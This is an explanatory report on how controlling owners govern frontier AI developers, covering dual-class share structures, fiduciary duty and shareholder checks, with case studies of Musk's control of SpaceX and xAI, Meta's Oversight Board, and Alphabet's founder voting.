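# Constraining a Controlling Owner of a Frontier AI Developer

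## What a controlling owner can do, and what could stop one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability. The best-known examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX (the rocket company that now owns Elon Musk's AI firm, xAI). Each has a controlling owner, meaning a person, group or entity whose votes or appointment rights decide who sits on the board. A controlling owner may have a large share of the profits, a small share or none. The other shareholders are called minority shareholders, even if together they own most of the company.

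Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) summarises the long-running debate about such arrangements. Supporters want founders with a vision to be protected from short-term market pressure, while critics hold that concentrated power weakens accountability. At most companies, the dispute is about shareholders' money. An AI developer's decisions also affect people who own no shares in it, so the checks that matter include some that were not designed to protect investors.

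### From a shareholder's vote to a training run

Shareholders, even controlling ones, do not manage a company. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board directs the business of a Delaware corporation unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. This rule applies to Anthropic, which is a Delaware corporation. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but every US state has an equivalent rule, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook.

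Shareholders elect the directors and must consent to some major transactions. The directors set long-term plans and strategy, and hire and fire the executives. The chief executive and the staff decide the rest, which at an AI developer is a great deal. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the power to halt decisions about advanced AI, singles out the decisions to start a very large training run, release a highly capable model, and let AI agents act outside a closed test environment. It adds that a release is only the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, someone has already chosen which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The budget determines safety spending, and the terms that management writes for customers determine a model's permitted uses.

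Suppose an owner wants to release a model a month early and the safety team objects. If the chief executive agrees with the owner, the release goes ahead. If the chief executive refuses, the owner needs directors who will appoint someone else. If the directors also refuse, the owner can replace them at the next election, or sooner where the company's rules allow it. Each step takes time and attracts attention, but a majority owner does not need minority votes for any of them. Often the owner is also the chief executive, so the board supervises the person who chooses its members. Musk, for example, is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX.

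Directors owe a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and all its shareholders, not just for the shareholder who appointed them. In some matters a controlling owner owes such a duty too. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the duty of loyalty forbids directors to serve their own interests or to break the law for profit, and it requires a good-faith effort to see that the company complies with regulation. The duty of care is much easier to meet. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision, even an unwise one, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and act in good faith and with due care. Courts intervene over a lapse in care only if it amounts to gross negligence, and even then the company's charter can free directors from paying damages.

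A rushed release or a cut in the safety budget would normally fall under the duty of care, so fiduciary duty is weakest for roughly the decisions that would most worry an outsider. Some developers have tried to adjust this by becoming public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account of its governance, says this status gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh wider effects when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a system. That latitude protects a cautious board but does little to make an unwilling board act cautiously.

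### One founder, several founders, or a purpose

A single founder is the simplest kind of controlling owner. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the document that offered its shares to the public, states that Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the offering. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta similarly. Such an owner doesn't need anyone else's agreement, and the company's conduct depends heavily on one person's judgement, health and attention.

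Founders can also hold control as a group. Anthropic's seven co-founders do so through a jointly owned company, and the founders of the software firm Palantir do so through a trust. A group has at least one internal check, since its members can disagree. The strength of that check depends on what the rules require when members disagree, and on whether they think differently enough to disagree at all.

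The members of a nonprofit or trust control the company for a purpose, not for their own return. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, while the founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters. People who cannot profit from a decision have less reason to favour profit when making it. But they also have less to lose by being passive, and they may depend on the company's managers for nearly everything they know about it.

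### How votes come apart from ownership

The usual tool is dual-class shares, a structure with two or more classes of shares, some carrying more votes than others. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

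Take a company in which one holder owns a fraction *b* of the equity, in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The holder has *kb* votes for every 1 − *b* votes outside, so the holder's share of the votes is

*kb* / (*kb* + 1 − *b*).

This exceeds one half when *kb* is greater than 1 − *b*, or equivalently when *b* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

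*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares. The founder holds 91 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 909 with one vote each, so the founder can outvote the public 910 to 909. With only 90 shares, the founder would lose control, because the public could win 910 to 900. The gap between an owner's share of the votes and its share of the profits is called the wedge. For the founder with 91 shares, the wedge is about 41 percentage points.

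| Votes per high-vote share (*k*) | Equity needed for a majority of votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 70 | 1.4% |

Most dual-class companies give each high-vote share at least ten times as many votes as an ordinary share. Lyft and Pinterest chose a ratio of twenty, and the founder of the games company Zynga had a ratio of seventy.

The formula assumes that the controlling owner holds all the high-vote shares. If other people hold a fraction *c* of the company's equity in high-vote shares, the threshold rises to (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)/(*k* + 1). These holders tend to sell over time, and at many companies their shares then convert to ordinary one-vote shares. A founder's voting control can therefore increase without the founder doing anything.

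A company's charter can also set an owner's voting power directly, instead of tying it to the size of the owner's stake. Ford's charter gives the founding family 40% of the votes, and Bebchuk and Kastiel found that the family kept that 40% even as its equity shrank from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of the board with less than 11% of the equity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share with 50.1% of the general votes and no economic rights. The founders also own ordinary shares, which give them a substantial financial stake in the company, but their control no longer depends on keeping that stake.

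Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the wedge between an owner's voting power and equity stake matters to more than investors because it affects the owner's incentives. If a change would make the company more valuable but cost the owner $100 million in private benefits, such as status or favourable deals, an owner with 30% of the equity gains only if the change adds more than $333 million to the company's value. At 10% the figure is $1 billion, and at 5% it is $2 billion. The smaller the stake, the more harm to the company an owner can rationally tolerate. The model assumes a self-interested owner, so it is a poor fit for a founder who cares mostly about something other than money, and it does not fit a charitable trust at all.

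Stock exchanges exempt a "controlled company", meaning one with a majority owner, from some of their rules on board independence. SpaceX and Anthropic both described themselves as controlled companies in their filings, and SpaceX said it intended to use exemptions.

### Where a check could come from

Votes and board seats are the weakest constraints on a majority owner. Minority shareholders can win only where the rules exclude the owner's votes, as in a majority-of-the-minority vote, or reserve some board seats for the minority. Independent directors can ask questions and refuse consent, but the owner can usually remove them. A sunset, a rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event, can be weaker than it sounds. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, has one tied to the founders' holdings, but Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that its two founders could each reduce their stake from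 about 18% of the equity to 1.4% and still keep control.

Courts can constrain a controlling owner without needing the owner's votes. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or controlling owner. Judges look hardest at self-dealing, in which the owner stands on both sides of a transaction or takes a benefit that the other shareholders do not share. Much depends on who legally counts as a controller. In 2014 a Delaware court accepted that a holder of 17% could be one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026) explains that, since a 2025 change in the law, a holder of less than a third of the votes cannot count as controlling based on shares alone. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) objects that the new definition leaves out many founders whose influence far exceeds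 their votes. The definition still covers the majority owners of AI developers.

Financiers and staff have no formal veto, but they can leave. *Ousted*, by Aran and Pollman, shows that a substantial number of founders have resigned as chief executive under pressure while still holding strong or even controlling votes. Poor results, legal trouble, employees and public anger all played a part. They concede that the frequency is hard to measure and that some founders come back. A founder who resigns may also keep the votes. Investors have most leverage while a founder still needs to raise more money, and a stock-market listing can relieve that need for a while. For example, Anthropic's share sale was worth about $79 billion before fees at the price it announced on 18 November (Anthropic 2026). Investors may also want an AI developer to go faster, which makes it harder to rely on them for restraint.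 Rosenbacke and colleagues think that investors are currently betting mostly on speed.

Purpose bodies exist to block decisions for reasons other than profit. Some are purpose trusts, which serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Others hold a golden share, a single share with a veto or an appointment right and little or no economic value. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter call the people in this role mission guardians, meaning people with no financial stake who may override investors for the sake of the company's purpose. Where such a body elects the board, it is itself the controlling owner, which raises the question of who checks the guardians.

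A company is subject to government regulation whatever its share structure. A regulator can fine it, order it to change a product or, if a statute allows, keep the product off the market. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to two weaknesses: governments can regulate only within their borders, and they depend on the same companies for their own operations and sometimes for investment and taxes. Some developers have invited in outside evaluators, who can inspect and warn. As far as the authors could see in October 2026, no developer had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

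### Four questions for every case

These checks differ so much that it helps to compare them by who holds each one, which decisions it covers, whether the owner can remove or rewrite it, and whether anyone has ever used it.

In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, adopted a plan for a new class of shares, which passed because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that he needed to keep at least 12.8% of the equity to hold his majority, and that the plan would have cut this to about 4.3%. Shareholders sued, and in September 2017 the company dropped the plan for the time being, before any ruling against it. (Bebchuk was an expert in the lawsuit, and Kastiel assisted him.) Minority shareholders could challenge the plan in a Delaware court, and Zuckerberg could not use his votes to override the court. But this check applied to a change in the share structure from which he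 stood to benefit personally, and would hardly have applied to a decision about a product.

A court can unwind a share plan years later, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. A check on an irreversible decision like releasing weights is not worth much unless it operates beforehand.

The owner's power to rewrite a check is easiest to see in a company's own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rulebook for managing the risks of its models, reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. The company controls these revisions, whether they make the policy stricter or looser.

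The question about use draws on Rosenbacke and colleagues, who call a stopping power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want a company to name the person who holds the power, the date it took effect and a number outsiders can verify, and to show that someone has used the power or tested it under independent observation. If neither has happened, they want the company to admit it. They argue that organisations often adopt structures that look respectable and then work around them. One of their examples is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper is a proposal based largely on analogies with older institutions, and three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

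A record of past vetoes may not show whether the check works, because an owner who expects a veto may never propose anything that would provoke one. The paper partly allows for this by warning against treating the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops can mean either alert supervision or poor work earlier on. It favors counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to use the stop. That is better evidence, but companies seldom publish it, and from outside, a veto that deters the owner can look the same as one that does not work.

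## SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk has run xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, since March 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, and in June SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. Investors could not buy a stake in Musk's rocket or satellite internet businesses without also buying a stake in the AI developer.

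Musk was on both sides of each purchase, and SpaceX accounts for them as deals between companies under common control. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), three officials responsible for public pension funds, cited reports that valued SpaceX and xAI together at about $1.25 trillion. They objected that when SpaceX bought xAI, SpaceX did not yet have public shareholders or the kind of independent committee that companies ordinarily use for a deal with a controlling owner.

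The purchase also gave Musk more votes. xAI had promised him shares as its value rose, and the purchase converted these into promised Class A shares in SpaceX, which carry one vote each. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the arrangement, including a first instalment of about 25 million shares that he had already earned, and granted him 302 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He will fully own them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and completes data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. In January he had received another billion Class B shares on similar terms, including a Mars colony of at least a million people. Musk may never meet these conditions, but he can vote all the shares in the meantime. The two grants carried about a fifth of SpaceX's votes at the listing.

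### The terms of control

SpaceX set out its rules in a draft prospectus dated 3 June 2026. *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*, from orthogonal.info, dates the final version 12 June. The public bought Class A shares. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities, and a Class B share generally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it.

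Class B holders, voting on their own, also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to five of the eight seats. All shareholders together elect the other three. Musk was due to hold about 92% of Class B and 82% of all votes after the offering, so he decides who fills all eight.

The separate right to five seats would matter mainly if Musk sold most of his shares. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, or 3.6% of the company. If they kept them, Musk would need about 12% of the equity to retain a majority of all votes, but only slightly more than 3.6% to retain a majority of Class B, and so the five seats. The 1.3 billion shares he has not yet earned would be enough on their own to give him that Class B majority for as long as he kept them. The right has no sunset clause, and the Council of Institutional Investors, or CII (2026), objected in a letter to SpaceX that it lasts as long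 as any Class B share is outstanding.

SpaceX's board, unlike most, cannot dismiss the chief executive. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Levine and colleagues called him "unfireable without his own consent". Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia quoted in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), expected the terms to "essentially eliminate investor input" for as long as the company exists. Musk can dismiss any other director without giving a reason by signing a written consent, with no meeting or advance notice.

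If the directors voted to delay a new Grok model over a safety concern, they could not dismiss Musk for ignoring them, and they could lose their seats the same day.

Class B holders can veto changes to their own rights, as well as certain mergers and sales of the company. Class A holders have no such protection. Texas law would give them a separate vote on some matters, but SpaceX's charter opts out of it.

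As a controlled company, SpaceX does not need a board with an independent majority, but five of its eight directors are independent by the exchange's definition. A director can meet that definition despite a long association with Musk. Of the five, Ira Ehrenpreis is also on Tesla's board, and Steve Jurvetson was on it for eleven years. SpaceX does use its exemption for the committee that handles pay and nominations, since one of its three members, Antonio Gracias, does not meet the definition.

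Almost any dispute between shareholders and the company, its directors or its controlling owner must go first to the Texas Business Court. A case goes to private arbitration in Houston only if another court refuses, in a final judgment, to transfer it to the Business Court. Claims under the federal Securities Exchange Act are the most likely to end up in arbitration, because only federal courts can hear them.

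In either setting, shareholders give up the right to a jury. They also cannot bring a class action unless the company agrees. This matters most to small investors, for whom a case is rarely worth the cost unless thousands share it. If more than three arbitration claims arise from the same events, all but the first must wait for the first to finish. A derivative suit requires at least 3% of the company's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Texas law permits this threshold.

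In another clause, SpaceX gives up its claim to certain business opportunities that reach its directors, unless they are presented to the directors expressly and solely in their capacity as SpaceX representatives. If a supplier brings Musk an AI project that would suit both SpaceX and Tesla, which he also runs, he may be free to take it to Tesla.

### How much Musk holds

Published figures for Musk's stake range from 42% to 85%. Some measure votes and others equity. They also differ in whether they include shares he has not yet earned and another 350 million he has options to buy.

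The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported in April that Musk had 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. The share counts in SpaceX's June filing give almost the same figures, 78.8% and 42.5%, excluding both the unearned shares and the new shares for the public. The early reports therefore very probably left out the unearned shares.

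investingLive (2026) took a figure of 85.1% from SpaceX's first public filing, on 20 May. The June filing gives 84.4% after the offering in a passage that includes his options, and 82.4% in passages that do not. This suggests that the May figure included the options too. The sale of new shares accounts for the remaining 0.7 points.

| Published figure | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|
| 79% of votes, 42% of equity (April) | Before the offering, without unearned shares or options |
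| 85.1% of votes (May) | Before the offering, with unearned shares and options |
| 82.4% of votes (June) | After the offering, with unearned shares but not options |
| 82.3% of votes (June) | The same, if the underwriters bought all the extra shares on offer to them |
| 48.4% holding (August) | Equity after the offering, probably with unearned shares and options |

The June share counts imply that Musk held 46.4% of the equity without his options and 47.8% with them, which is close to the August figure. Without the options, the wedge between his share of the votes and his share of the equity was about 36 percentage points at the listing. He has a large majority of the votes in every calculation, so these differences don't affect who controls the company.

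### Why he wants control

Musk has given his reasons mostly in connection with Mars and Tesla. In a 2013 email to SpaceX's staff, he argued against going public before the company had a system for getting people to Mars, because he feared public ownership might make reaching Mars less likely. The concern is reasonable, because a Mars colony might take decades to pay off, if it ever does, and an investor who plans to sell in five years has good reason to vote against spending on it.

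In January 2024, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. He wanted enough votes to be influential, but not so many that other shareholders couldn't overrule him. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Weigh Dual-Class IPO Shares to Empower Musk* (2026) linked SpaceX's plan for two share classes to a structure he had suggested for Tesla. But SpaceX's final terms give him far more than the 25% of votes he sought at Tesla, and other shareholders cannot overrule him.

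SpaceX defends its takeover barriers by saying that they make a hostile bidder negotiate, which could lead to a better offer. This argument is common, but it doesn't justify leaving the company's directors unable to dismiss the chief executive.

### What the pension officials asked for

Thomas DiNapoli is the comptroller of New York State, Mark Levine is the comptroller of New York City, and Marcie Frost runs CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Together they represent funds with more than $1 trillion. They wrote to SpaceX on 13 May, a week before its first public filing, so they relied on press reports of its plans. They made six demands, which the table compares with the terms in the June filing.

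| Demand | Terms in June |
|---|---|
| One vote per share, or an end to extra votes within seven years | Not met |
| No rule that makes removal of the chief executive or chair depend on that person's consent | Not met |
| A majority-independent board, a separate chair, and independent committees | Partly met: the board has an independent majority and the audit committee's first two members are independent, but Musk is both chief executive and chair |
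| No compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims | Not met, although arbitration is a fallback |
| No 3% threshold for derivative suits | Not met |
| Approval of major deals with Musk's other companies by independent directors and by a majority-of-the-minority vote that nobody can waive | No such shareholder vote appears among the voting rights |

The letter may not have caused the partial success, since SpaceX could already have planned that board. The sixth demand would have had little effect on Musk's daily running of the company. He could still have chosen directors, budgets and products, and would have been limited only where his other companies stood to gain.

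### Why selling is a weak check

An investor who dislikes how a company is run can usually sell. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and to attract staff with shares.

Index funds have largely given up the choice of which companies to own. An index fund promises to match a published list of companies, usually by holding each in proportion to its market value. If SpaceX is on the list, the fund buys it, and the manager cannot sell just because Musk is impossible to dismiss. Only the firm that compiles the list can leave SpaceX out. A pension fund could move its money to an index that excludes SpaceX, but would risk falling behind the market if SpaceX did well.

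Levine and colleagues said that their funds, like virtually all public pension funds, hold large index-tracking investments. They considered SpaceX's admission to the major US indices "a near certainty over time" because of its size. This weakened their bargaining position, since SpaceX could expect to get their money eventually whether or not it met their demands.

Investors who are free to sell have limited influence too. A low share price can attract a bidder who would replace management, but nobody can take over SpaceX without Musk's agreement. The company also raised about $75 billion from the basic offering, at the expected price of $135 a share, which reduces its immediate need for new investors.

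Shareholders who stay and protest face other obstacles. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, they must have held $1 million in shares or 3% of the voting shares for six months. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk hold about 18%, so the sponsors of any such proposal must ask Musk for his support.

### After the listing

SpaceX sharply increased its AI spending in its first quarter as a public company, Fortune (2026) reported in August. It lost $541 million in the three months to June on revenue of $7.8 billion. Its satellite internet business was a major source of cash, with revenue up 66% in a year. A standalone AI developer has to persuade outside investors to cover its losses, but Musk can now fund AI from another part of the same company. In the following quarter SpaceX made a profit of $4.4 billion, its first since the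 listing, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla-SpaceX Merger Vote Would Need 50% of Shares* (2026).

A plan to merge with Tesla was the first serious test of how SpaceX would treat minority shareholders. The idea was already circulating in June, when legal experts told The Business Times, for *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026), that shareholders who objected could do little. In October both companies formed special committees of independent directors. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reported that Tesla described its committee's purpose more vaguely than SpaceX did, as "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX. Chittum (2026) reported in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* that Musk publicly supported a merger but called himself a "conflicted party" and stayed out of the talks.

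The two groups of minority shareholders had very different protection. Musk has only about 20% of Tesla's votes. According to Chittum, Musk told investors that a merger would need the support of a majority of all Tesla's shares, so unvoted shares would count against it. If his 20% counted in favour, the merger would need another 30%, which is three-eighths of the remaining shares. If holders of 70% of the remaining shares voted, about 54% of their votes would have to be in favour. The threshold is demanding, but it is not a majority-of-the-minority vote unless the rules exclude Musk's shares.

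SpaceX's minority shareholders had no comparable power. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of those outstanding. Buying Tesla with shares would have far exceeded that threshold, but Musk could have won the vote alone. The other shareholders therefore depended on the SpaceX committee to refuse a bad price, and on the courts if it didn't. Musk had the votes to replace the committee's members, although doing so during the talks would have given useful evidence to anyone who sued him.

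Tesla's shareholders also stood to lose influence. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) argued that a merger would dilute everyone's holdings except Musk's. That is not quite right for votes at SpaceX, where Musk's share would also have fallen. But if SpaceX had paid with new one-vote shares at roughly the market values of early December, he would have had a little over 70% of the votes in the merged company, and Tesla's shareholders would no longer have been able to outvote him.

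Tesla's lenders had already negotiated their own protection. *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Tesla's credit agreements of 29 September, worth $30 billion, allowed a merger with a company Musk controls only with two investment-grade credit ratings for 90 days. This requirement protected the lenders' chances of repayment but did not address whether the price was fair to shareholders.

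On 7 December, Tesla and SpaceX announced that their merger talks had ended without agreement on price and other terms. Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower and SpaceX's 2.6% lower (Berkowitz, 2026, *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*). Advisers and investors had expected Tesla's shareholders to want a premium of around 20% (Landymore, 2026, *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*). The analyst Dan Ives thought that a deal required more than $475 per Tesla share and that SpaceX's board could not accept this.

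A plan Musk favoured had failed, at least for the time being, without a lawsuit or a shareholder vote. The prospect of a vote at Tesla probably helped to stop it, because it gave Tesla's committee a reason to hold out for a price that shareholders would accept. SpaceX's committee may also have bargained seriously for its own shareholders, but the public statements don't reveal which side refused what. Berkowitz warns that the announcement could be a negotiating move. Stumpf reports in *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* that both committees have dissolved, though the companies could form new ones.

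### The four questions at SpaceX

Formally, the directors and the courts have the power to constrain Musk. Minority shareholders have very little, because Musk can outvote them on everything and they have no separate vote. Tesla's shareholders have had more influence over a SpaceX plan than SpaceX's own minority shareholders have.

The board has authority over every decision, including those about training runs, safety budgets and the release of Grok models. Courts are mainly useful against self-dealing and fraud. Tesla's shareholders have a say only in deals that involve Tesla.

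**Can the owner remove or rewrite the constraints?** Musk can replace the directors at any time, and he can veto any change to the Class B rights that let him do so. He can't remove a judge, but the company's rules already limit who can sue, where, and whether they can sue together. He would find it harder to overrule Tesla's shareholders while he has only a fifth of the votes there. His votes give him no power over regulators, some of whom have investigated Grok.

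Since the listing, the clearest use of a check on Musk has been in the merger of two of his companies, where the two committees failed to agree on the price. There is no public example of SpaceX's directors or shareholders stopping or delaying an AI model against his wishes.

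## Meta's Oversight Board and DeepMind under Google

SpaceX's directors depend on Musk for their seats, so they are poorly placed to restrain him. Meta and Google have each tried a body meant to be more independent of the owner. Mark Zuckerberg created the Oversight Board to rule on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and it decides real cases within narrow limits. Google promised an ethics board to the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company it bought in 2014, but that board seems to have met only once.

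### What outside shareholders can do

Zuckerberg has 61% of Meta's votes and roughly 13% of its equity, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI. He now owns nearly all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so he needs only about 9.1% of the equity for a majority, down from the 12.8% that Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated. He could sell around 30% of his stake and still outvote everyone else.

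On 27 May 2026, Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal asking the board to move to one vote per share by phasing out the extra votes some shares carry, preferably within seven years (PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against, or 26.5% support. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* subtracted Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from those against to get 85.2% support. The subtraction is safe if he voted all his shares the same way, because he had more votes than were cast in favour.

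| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Link executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

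Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes on the one-vote proposal, so it could not have won more than 31% without his support. The proposal was only a request, so even a majority would not have bound the board. His votes also decide who sits on the board. John Elkann, a director who attended fewer than 75% of meetings in 2025, kept his seat but would have won only 44.6% of the vote without Zuckerberg's votes.

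The table also shows a limit to what equal voting would achieve. Most outside shareholders want more power over Meta, but most voted against both AI proposals. They may have disliked the wording or the sponsors, so these votes are a rough guide to their views on AI. Their support for proposals on a given subject can also fall. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, reported that a 2025 proposal about hate on Meta's platforms won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. A 2026 proposal on the same subject won about 21%.

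Shareholders did better in court, where they challenged Facebook's plan to give every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share held. Zuckerberg had promised to give away nearly all his Facebook shares during his lifetime, and the plan would have let him part with two-thirds of his equity without losing any votes. Facebook withdrew the plan in 2017, days before a trial at which he was due to testify. He said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and keep control for 20 years or more without the new shares, but the timing suggests that the trial mattered too. The shareholders' success only preserved the existing structure, which already gave him control.

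Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the kind of non-voting shares that Facebook gave up. These Class C shares make up 45% of all Alphabet shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so these awards dilute the founders' equity but not their votes. Larry Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, through Class B shares with ten votes each. Together they have 52.7% of the votes, while PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* puts their combined equity at under 11%.

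A proposal at Alphabet to give each share one vote won 31.1% of the vote in June 2026, or an estimated 95.9% excluding Class B votes. The estimate assumes that every Class B holder voted against, so it is the highest plausible figure. Excluding only Page's and Brin's votes gives about 79%. As at Meta, no proposal about AI would have passed even with the Class B votes excluded. The most popular, on oversight of AI training data, would have reached 37.6%.

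Alphabet differs from Meta and SpaceX in that neither founder holds a voting majority alone. If Page and Brin disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the outcome. The 2026 results show no sign of disagreement between them.

### How the Oversight Board works

Zuckerberg once said that Facebook should not make "so many important decisions about free expression and safety" on its own, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*. The company had strong reasons to share responsibility. By 2018 it faced scandals over privacy, elections and human rights, and Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, describe a company in crisis that users did not trust to protect their rights. As the board's co-chairs, they have an interest in telling the story this way, but few people would dispute that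 the company was in crisis.

Meta put a trust between itself and the Oversight Board. Meta pays money into the trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta chose the trustees, who formally appoint the members. Meta says that it cannot fire members and that neither its employees nor their spouses can serve. When Meta added $150 million to its original $130 million, the Oversight Board explained that the trust's terms make Meta's contributions irrevocable and restrict them to the board's work.

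Meta must comply when the board rules that a post should stay up or come down. On wider policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer within 60 days but can refuse. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. This is substantial influence for an advisory body, but Meta had the final choice over which recommendations to implement, and the figure counts a small clarification the same as a major policy change.

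The irrevocable trust protects only the money Meta has already paid. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's 2026 budget significantly and signalled further cuts, and staff expected layoffs. It was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) described a possible full split, after which the board would serve other platforms and find its own funding.

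Meta's spokesperson replied that "nothing has changed" about its commitment to fund the board through 2028. A source told Engadget (*Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*) that Meta had so far paid only half of the smaller of its 2028 instalments. In late May the board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced more money in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, writing that it would secure operations through 2028 and that Meta would continue to refer cases. Tolomia (2026) noted in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the announcement gave no amount, but MediaPost cited a Reuters figure of $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

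Meta could have removed this dependence with an endowment. A $750 million fund would provide $30 million a year at a 4% withdrawal rate, and would equal about 3% of Meta's $22.9 billion operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Meta instead pays in instalments, which gives the board a reason to worry about its next budget whenever it criticises the company. There is no direct evidence that this worry has softened a ruling, and the board has criticised Meta sharply.

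### The rule changes of January 2025

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump began his second term, Zuckerberg announced changes to Meta's content moderation. The company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and now removes them only if a user complains.

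These changes affected far more posts than the board could ever review, but the board could not block them because they were changes of policy. Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) quotes the board's April complaint that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board also objected that Meta had published nothing about any prior study of the effects on human rights, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. It urged Meta to assess the harm the changes might do.

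The board could still apply the new rules to individual posts and recommend changes to them. It was like a court that can decide cases but cannot strike down a law. Such a court is useful to the person whose case it hears, and its reasoning may shape the law over time. But Zuckerberg could rewrite the rules the board applied without consulting it or breaking any promise about its powers.

### Meta's AI models

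No comparable body covers Meta's AI models. The board can rule on an AI-generated image that someone posts on Instagram, but it cannot stop Meta from training a model, releasing its weights or changing how its chatbot talks to children. It has asked for a role in one related area, Meta's use of AI to moderate posts. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board calls for independent oversight of these systems and urges Meta to share its test results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

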